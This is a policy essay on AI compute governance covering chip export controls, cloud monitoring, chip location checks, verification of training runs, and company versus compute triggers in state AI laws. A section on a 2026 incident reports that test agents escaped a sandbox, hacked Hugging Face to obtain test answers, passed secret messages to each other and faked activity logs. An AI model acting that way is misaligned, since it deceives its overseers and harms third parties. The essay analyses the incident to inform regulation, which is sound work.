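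These are forecasts from anonymous sources. Reuters' sources also blamed part of both companies' delays on American developers getting better at stopping Chinese companies from distilling their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation mostly slow the updates between flagships, whereas the limits on rented computing affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. If he is right, Kimi K4 will be a better test of the rule than GLM-5.5, which was due for release only days after the rule took effect.

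Moonshot is already looking for substitutes. It has stepped up its search for computing to rent in Europe, where the data centre rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

### Chinese chips and better methods

Chinese chips are the only substitute that would remove the chokepoint altogether, but for now they are scarce. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training, although Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Mint reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects but that Huawei made fewer of them.

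Export controls hold back Chinese chip production by denying factories the best lithography machines, but by denying Chinese developers Nvidia's chips, they also give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to nothing, and he has long argued that restrictions haven't slowed China's progress. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about Huawei's customers doesn't depend on his claims. Chan also expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term and China's industry to become less vulnerable to controls later.

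Better training methods weaken the chokepoint even if China's chip supply stays the same. If they improve threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a model that takes 16,000 chips today could be trained in the same 70 days with about 5,300 chips next year, 1,800 the year after and 600 in the third year, which is below the 750-chip limit. The bureau could lower the limit, but it would then have to license many more data centres, and most of their customers would be doing nothing of concern.

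Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer succeeded through efficient design or by evading export controls. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture. According to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot to release breakthrough Kimi K3 AI model for download*, a White House official accused the company of training the model on banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. If the official is right, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot. Even if Moonshot is right, they constrained the company less than their designers hoped. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by examining the finished model.

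Chinese developers can also reach users without supplying the chips themselves. Mint observed that when DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, hosting companies elsewhere can run the models on their own Nvidia hardware. A chip shortage in China then limits what the developers can train and earn, but not how many people use their models.

### Quantity and use

Chip controls work best where an authority can decide a case by counting chips. A company that wants 16,000 advanced chips needs a supplier, a building, a large electricity connection and years of servicing, and somebody may notice at each step. Smugglers move chips in smaller lots, at higher prices and without the maker's support. Even controls that some smugglers evade can therefore keep a developer from matching the largest American clusters, which is most of what the policy's supporters want.

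The use of the chips is much harder to enforce. Ansari points out that export controls assume that somebody can verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, and notice when it moves to a third country, but that the controls themselves provide no means of doing either. (Chips that report their location or count their own operations might help, if anyone can make them secure.)

The remote access rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer. A Chinese retailer can rent any amount of foreign computing for this purpose, as long as the system does nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement. But the same chips can train a language model overnight. The exporter in California won't see the difference, and the company operating the chips in Singapore will see it only if it examines its customer's work.

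An export licence also has little to do with whether a model is safe. Its conditions concern the buyer's nationality, military links and security, and none requires the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities. A British company could lawfully receive a shipment and train a model that helps novices make pathogens. An American company that trains its models in Texas doesn't need an export licence.

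## Checking where chips are and what they do

An export licence covers one shipment, and the authority that granted it learns little about the chips after delivery. Cloud companies could tell the authority who rents the chips and for how long. The chips could also respond to timed signals, with the delay showing the maximum distance they could be from the sender, or keep logs that an inspector could use to check claims about a training run. Cloud records are the easiest to get because providers already keep them.

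### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), as summarized in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), gives cloud companies four roles: securing customers' work, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules by refusing service. A provider already knows which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, how they are wired together, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them, and it uses this information to bill customers and catch fraud. It may know less about the customer, which could be a shell company, so proposals for customer identification would have it find out who owns and runs the company and what the computing is for.

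Large training runs are fairly easy to spot in these records, because thousands of chips work at high load for weeks. Ansari's earlier study of hardware controls reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. Even at that accuracy, most flags can be wrong when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that interest the authority, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It flags 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in six is right. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

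A cloud provider can't see the training data, the purpose of the run or the finished model's abilities without looking into the customer's files. Training a model to design medicines could result in the same bill as training one to design toxins. Reinforcement learning makes the provider's records harder to interpret, because a model generating attempts during training probably looks a lot like one answering customers' questions.

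Janet Egan and Heim suggested a method that doesn't require the provider to open the customer's files. The provider adds up chip-hours and issues a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a compute threshold. At full speed, the 16,000 chips in the earlier example would take 2.8 million chip-hours, or about a week, to perform 10^25 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 7 million chip-hours. A provider that can't measure utilisation has to assume full speed, so it will warn about many runs that are still well below the threshold.

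Customers can also divide a run among several providers. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. To detect this, providers would have to pool their records, which contain their customers' commercial secrets. Privacy becomes a bigger problem if the duty extends from training to everyday use, because providers would then be monitoring what individual people ask.

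Duties on cloud companies would also cover the leading developers unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. An authority could compare OpenAI's account of a training run with its cloud provider's, but when Google trains a model on its own computers, there is no separate provider whose account could be compared.

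The United States has tried to introduce such duties. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then and does not seem to have issued one since.

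The order had also set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. The 16,000-chip cluster would have been far below that threshold, though it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in six months.

The remote access rule of November 2026 concerns who owns the customer, not whether a training run is dangerous. The Remote Access Security Act would give that rule a firmer legal basis by treating the rental of a controlled chip as an export. It passed the House by a large majority in January 2026, according to Schneider, Patel and Nanos in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, but the Senate had scheduled no vote by mid-November. The act would cover only clusters that a single customer rents and that are big enough for frontier training. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote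 use of chips abroad. It is more likely to become law because congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A signal that goes out and back in *t* milliseconds can therefore have reached nothing farther away than

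*d* = 150 × *t* kilometres

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so the real distance is usually less than 100 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. An inspector who wants certainty still has to use 150 kilometres, because part of the route might be a radio link.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted "landmark" server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from Singapore. It can't be in China, because even Hainan in the far south is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

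A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres. It might be in Hainan, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. More landmark servers can narrow the area, but while a fast reply to any of them shows that the chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, and relaying the signal through a computer in Malaysia to a chip in China would only add to the delay. A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and leave a machine in Malaysia that answers in its place, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key. Satellite positioning is more precise but easier to fake, and its signals don't get through data centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.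 Timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not two neighbouring data centres.

The equipment seems affordable. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET at Georgetown, is more cautious and calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". It prefers timed signals to other methods such as video inspections, with physical inspections to follow up leads. But it warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

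Much of the work would be following up on the chips' signals. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of 100,000 tracked chips stopped responding each month because of faults, moves and maintenance, inspectors would have 1,000 unresponsive chips to explain, and a few smuggled ones could easily go unnoticed among them. Someone also has to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET proposes giving one body that job for all chips and having a certified third party run the servers, because chip sellers have a conflict of interest.

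Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia passes whether its user is a local hospital or a Chinese developer renting more computing than the limit allows.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The United States may soon require location checks on chips by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require them, in May 2025. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

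The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill does not specify a method. Timed signals, site inspections and sworn statements from companies would all qualify, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A sworn statement from a smuggler's shell company is very weak evidence of where the chips are, so the requirement's effectiveness depends heavily on which methods the department accepts.

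According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. On its own, that duty would give sellers a reason not to look for it. The duty is more useful when combined with automatic location checks, because sellers would then receive the evidence whether they wanted it or not.

The chip industry objected that the requirements were untested and might be infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its Fleet Intelligence software does part of what the bill would require. Customers install it on their servers, where it reads data from the chips and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia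 official said in 2025 that the software could estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

On 30 November 2026, the day before House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software, and promised to visit customers after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the millions in use. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it named no penalty for customers who fail to comply. The obvious penalty would be to refuse them more chips,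 which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

Chips sold before any such rule are harder to check. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it cryptographically confirms a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Owners also have to install it, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

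In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, of the Blackwell Ultra generation, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The internet addresses pointed to China, but Lava warned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026).

In November the researcher Will Depue showed that a model's published weights can retain traces of the chip that generated its random starting values. His method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models where it was already known, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. The method also found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. This supports the White House official's claim that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips, but the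 traces don't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

Foreign buyers have reasons to resist tracking. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. An earlier text of the Chip Security Act said that it did not require a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a set area, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This would stop smugglers, but it would also let Washington shut down a lawful customer's data centre in a trade dispute, and a buyer who expects that has a good reason to consider Huawei.

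### Checking a claimed training run

Neither a location check nor a cloud bill can prove how a developer trained a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this without constant supervision. According to Ansari's summary, it relies on logs from the chips and a record that the developer keeps.

1. During training, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the weights at intervals. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change, and stores the code or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The code doesn't reveal the weights.
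2. The inspector selects chips at random and reads their logs.
3. The developer accounts for the logged codes with a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and the saved snapshots.
4. The inspector checks that the snapshots produce the logged codes, then repeats some stretches of the training to see whether the stated data and settings really turn one snapshot into the next.

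Random selection keeps the number of inspections low. If a hidden run uses a share *f* of all the chips on a register, an inspector who examines *s* of them has a chance of about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

of finding at least one that took part. A run on 16,000 of a country's million chips uses 1.6 per cent of them, so 186 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The chips must have kept their logs since the run, and every chip must be on the register. A smuggled chip that is on no list can't turn up in the sample.

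Repeating part of the training is also practical. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 1 per cent of the run is 3.6 × 10^23 operations, which would take 1,000 chips about ten days. But the same calculation seldom gives exactly the same result on two large clusters, because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit. Shavit left the design of a provably secure and efficient protocol to later research.

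The transcript also contains almost everything a competitor would want. Cryptographers can in principle prove a statement about data without showing the data, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for runs of this size. He suggested that the two sides do the checking on a neutral cluster they both trust. Secure areas inside the chips might eventually help too. Nvidia's H100 has one that can confirm what software it runs, but the version Ansari examined couldn't cover several chips working together, and a frontier training run needs thousands.

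A simpler idea is a meter on the chip that counts operations, so that inspectors don't have to estimate them from chip-hours. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Two proposed designs would be harder to cheat. One spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, which together use less than 1 per cent of its transistors. Each circuit has an allowance of operations that runs down with use, and the chip stops working if nobody renews it. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it monitors all the data going in and out. If somebody breaks the seal, the processor erases its secret data and can permanently disable the chip. Nobody had built and tested either design.

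### What is ready and what is not

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some appear at two levels because their easy and secure versions differ a good deal. The lowest rating, "speculative", means nobody has a clear route to building the mechanism, though it may still be possible.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training runs when customers cooperate; rough estimates from electricity use; physical inspections; refusing cloud service; export controls; reporting duties |
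| Needs engineering, no new science | Customer identification across providers; location checks by timed signal; a register of chips |
| Needs research | Secure meters on chips; proof of a training run; secure areas spanning a whole cluster; off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign; chips that can't be linked into large clusters |

The ratings come from one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress they haven't published. Still, most of the usable methods are records and inspections, which work when the company being checked largely cooperates. Most methods that would constrain an owner who wants to cheat are still being researched.

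How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. A company that wants to avoid a fee will mostly try to alter software, which signed software already makes difficult. A criminal group with a modest laboratory might extract a key by measuring a chip's power use. A state can open a chip and rewire it under a microscope, but it can't do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a state inserts a weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that a treaty should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as seals on nuclear material do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Signs of tampering only help if an inspector later looks at the chip and the other governments are willing to act on what the inspector finds.

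### What a treaty would have to cover

Parties to an international agreement can't rely on each other's company records or courts, so they would need the strongest of these checks. Ansari's list for a treaty includes on-chip metering, proof of training runs, off-switches, physical inspections and controls on the supply of chipmaking equipment. Of these, only inspections and parts of the supply controls are usable now.

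Many treaty proposals would also apply to much smaller runs than American or European law does. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 chips of the kind in the example, and a run of 10^21 takes about a month on one. Inspectors enforcing the higher threshold could look for large buildings with large electricity bills, but the lower one would require them to account for single chips, including those in universities and offices.

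There is a lot of hardware to check, even under the higher threshold. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, with several million more sold but perhaps not yet installed. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the operating total. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. On these estimates, which Epoch AI calls tentative, inspectors who watched only the five best-supplied developers would miss the equivalent of more than 8 million H100s, enough for 500 clusters of 16,000. Much of that hardware is used to recommend videos, run other companies' models or serve cloud customers, but any of it that is well connected could be used for a training run.

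Sampling would help here as well. If each of the 16 million were a single chip, and all of them were on one worldwide register, inspecting about 3,000 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from a hidden 16,000-chip training run. Compiling that register would be the difficult part, because it would have to include chips that their owners have already hidden and Chinese-made chips that no American company can be told to track.

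It would also take years to put meters into enough of the world's chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and the new chips another 4 years to become widespread enough. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and the end of 2034. Such a requirement is enforceable because only a few companies make the chips, but he expects them to lose their dominance between 2032 and 2036, as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware. A treaty signed before the meters are widespread would have to start with inspections, electricity records and whatever the cloud companies can report.

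Ownership of computing may become more concentrated in the meantime. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows a third faster than the world total. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI hardware by watching two companies.

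## Developers as the target: rules triggered by the company

If a few companies come to own most of the world's AI hardware, an authority could monitor those companies instead of counting computing operations or tracing chips. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in detail that a frontier AI law should apply to a company because of its size and activities, and should then cover all its risky work, whichever model is involved.

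### The argument, premise by premise

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the claim that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI changed how it trained its flagship models and how long they reasoned before answering, but it remained one of the field's big spenders. A rule triggered by a company's spending would not have needed amending when reasoning models appeared. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators, who are mostly generalists, to understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

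Their second premise is that some risks come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of its models, rather than from any single model. A developer may guard a new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It may hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. It may also have a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could help somebody make a weapon.

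Third, model triggers lead to disputes over definitions. The European Commission has already had to rule on synthetic data, merged models and much else. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case. Suppose a model above the threshold invents a more efficient network design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's legal status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers supplied half the ideas. Two American states could easily answer these questions differently.

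A law that requires a report on each new model also needs a test for when a retrained or recombined model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest an alternative that would not need this test. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous.

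They conclude that the trigger should be the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The second condition would cover a well-funded newcomer before it had finished training a model. They do not specify the duties, and say they might disagree with each other about them. The possibilities range from simple disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to continuous inspections and staff clearances like those at a nuclear plant.

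American law supervises banks as institutions but approves drugs one product at a time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put frontier developers in the same category as banks. A hosted model, like a bank account, is a continuing service. Users find new ways around its safeguards, attackers plant instructions in web pages that an agent will read, and someone may have slipped malicious examples into the training data. Whether the model stays safe depends on how well the developer watches for these problems.

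The contrast between banks and drug makers is less sharp in practice, since drug regulators also inspect factories and collect reports of side effects for years after approval. Bank supervisors have audited accounts and long experience of how banks fail. A new AI authority would have no equivalent of a capital ratio and few past failures to learn from. The comparison is a good reason to supervise developers continuously, but regulators may not yet know how to do so.

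The third premise is the weakest, because a company trigger needs definitions too. Say a company spends $700 million in a year on AI researchers and rented computing, and buys $400 million of chips that it will use for four years. It has paid $1.1 billion, but its accounts will show a cost of $800 million for that year if it spreads the price of the chips evenly over their life. The sample wording doesn't settle which figure counts. It also covers only work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with roughly human reasoning abilities, which a company could dispute at length. Still, accountants have long-standing conventions for spreading costs, and auditors already check them, while nobody has comparable experience of counting synthetic data.

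### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A release licence would not have applied, because it takes effect when a developer plans to release a model, and OpenAI (2026) described this one as a prototype that it never meant to release. A ban on harmful uses would not have applied either, because it punishes users. The only user was the developer, and nobody had told the agents to attack another company. A compute threshold might have covered the model, depending on its training compute, which OpenAI keeps secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes that the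 10^26 threshold left the incident outside the rules.

A rule triggered by the company's spending would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of the model. The company was also the right target, because much of what went wrong concerned its staff and procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the breach became public, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The state of California alleges that OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. Tests of the model could have shown that it was good at hacking, which OpenAI knew, but not that the company would misjudge an alert.

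The incident therefore supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's second premise, for which they gave only hypothetical examples. It is weaker evidence for their choice of trigger. A law with a compute threshold, for example 10^25, could also have imposed duties on how the whole company monitors its tests, and might well have covered the same events. A company trigger wouldn't have helped much either if the only duty was to write a monitoring plan, because OpenAI already had internal policies, which the state alleges it broke.

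### Ways around a company trigger

A developer could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. American courts have dealt with similar tricks before. They sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner when the owner has abused it, usually to make the owner pay the company's debts. In labour law, courts can treat nominally separate firms as a single employer if they operate as one enterprise, and banking law has tests for companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such doctrines would work better than usual here, because there are so few frontier developers that a sham division would be obvious.

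Veil piercing is slow, though, because a judge has to examine each case after the fact. Legislators can instead write a common-control test into the trigger. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a company's affiliate as anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. The act adds the affiliates' revenues together, so a group that splits $900 million of revenue equally among three subsidiaries still counts as having $900 million. The act also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which might cover two independent companies that train a model together. A project with no clear owner would be much harder to fit into this definition.

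Adding up revenue across a corporate group determines who has the duties, but it doesn't make the parent liable for a subsidiary's fines. If the subsidiary that trains the model owns almost nothing, the state can win in court and still be unable to collect the fine unless it pierces the corporate veil to reach the parent's money. This is Shavell's problem of the offender who cannot pay, except that here the owner has deliberately left the subsidiary with too little money.

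Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about small companies. Anthropic put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. At $30 million each, a company could pay for 30 such runs in a year and stay below $1 billion. If models well behind the frontier can help people build weapons, a law that covers only the largest spenders will miss many of the companies that make such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the newest models will still pose distinct risks and need their own law. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They mention investing heavily in protecting infrastructure and limiting who may possess or use powerful models, though such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) concedes in its findings that smaller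 or less advanced developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

New York's act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so on paper it covers a Chinese company with customers there. In practice, the state can enforce it only if the company has American assets or wants to keep its American customers. Rules triggered by compute thresholds have the same limit, because they also place the duty on the foreign company.

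Company-based rules also depend heavily on what the company reports. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study what its agents had done. The groups could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A review with those limits would be of little use to a regulator.

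A government with legal powers can demand more, but it may wait a long time for an answer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Bank supervision works partly because examiners can show up at a bank and read its files. Neither California nor New York has given an agency that power over frontier developers.

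### The case for keeping compute

In April 2025, three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their argument, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI took the opposite view. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, were commenting on a report that a group of experts was preparing for the state of California. The report distinguished four kinds of threshold:

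- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its benchmark results;
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

Its draft preferred compute, in combination with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Arnold and Bernardo agreed, although they stressed that they were not writing on behalf of their institute. They thought that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, while the companies behind them vary a great deal. They judged that compute was the best way to set a threshold that follows the risk closely, is clear to those it affects and is hard to get around. They argued that uncertainties in counting compute rarely matter because models usually differ by factors of ten. They also argued that reasoning models had not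 made the measure useless, because when two models get equal time to reason, the one trained with more compute usually does better.

They expected any fixed numerical threshold to become obsolete, and called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Their other proposals would make the choice of trigger matter less. A law could combine compute with capability tests, place lighter duties on small companies, and exempt a model that had been in use for months without adding to a particular risk.

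Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train has weakened the claim that compute follows risk closely, at least near that threshold. The choice of trigger also depends on the duty. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but a poor way to decide which companies need to vet their staff or protect their algorithms, because a company whose latest model is small can still have valuable secrets to steal.

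### Two state laws with both triggers

California and New York combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

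| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties of a large developer | Publish and follow its own safety framework; publish risk assessments of new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus file a statement of who owns the company and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
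| Who receives the reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company must meet both tests to count as large, so the combination covers fewer companies than either test alone. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing would not count as large under either law. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would probably cover both. Lawmakers could also have counted companies that met either test, which would have covered more companies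 but created more paperwork.

The start-up would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But both statutes reserve their main civil penalties for large developers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains SB 53's penalties, applies them only to large developers. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue therefore faces no fine for breaching its duties.

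Both laws were originally stricter. California legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York at first defined large developers by compute and set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It then cut the fines by 90% and adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

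New York kept some tools that California lacks. Its new office can write rules and ask for further information. A large developer may not operate in the state without filing a statement, which must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company if it is privately held. This should make common control easier to establish. The specific penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the developer's unpaid share of the office's costs.

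### A covered company with nothing to report

In California's view, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident to the state. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A second trigger in the law, the definition of a critical safety incident, sets that threshold.

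California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the case. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and no such harm occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

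Commentators disagree about the evaluation clause. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took it to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the clause arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading fits the clause's wording better. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, but they were writing in July, before METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a good deal like deception. The remaining obstacle is showing that an attack with limited damage materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which a company's lawyers can contest almost indefinitely.

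Better wording on deception would still leave another gap, because the reporting duty covers only a developer's "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the research prototype took fewer operations than that, its behaviour was outside the duty even though OpenAI was a large frontier developer. California and New York use revenue to choose which companies to regulate, but then regulate them model by model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having the company report on all its systems.

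Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt, including in models used only internally. They also warn against tying this duty to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company could then reduce what it has to report by assessing less. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

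### Enforcement under older laws

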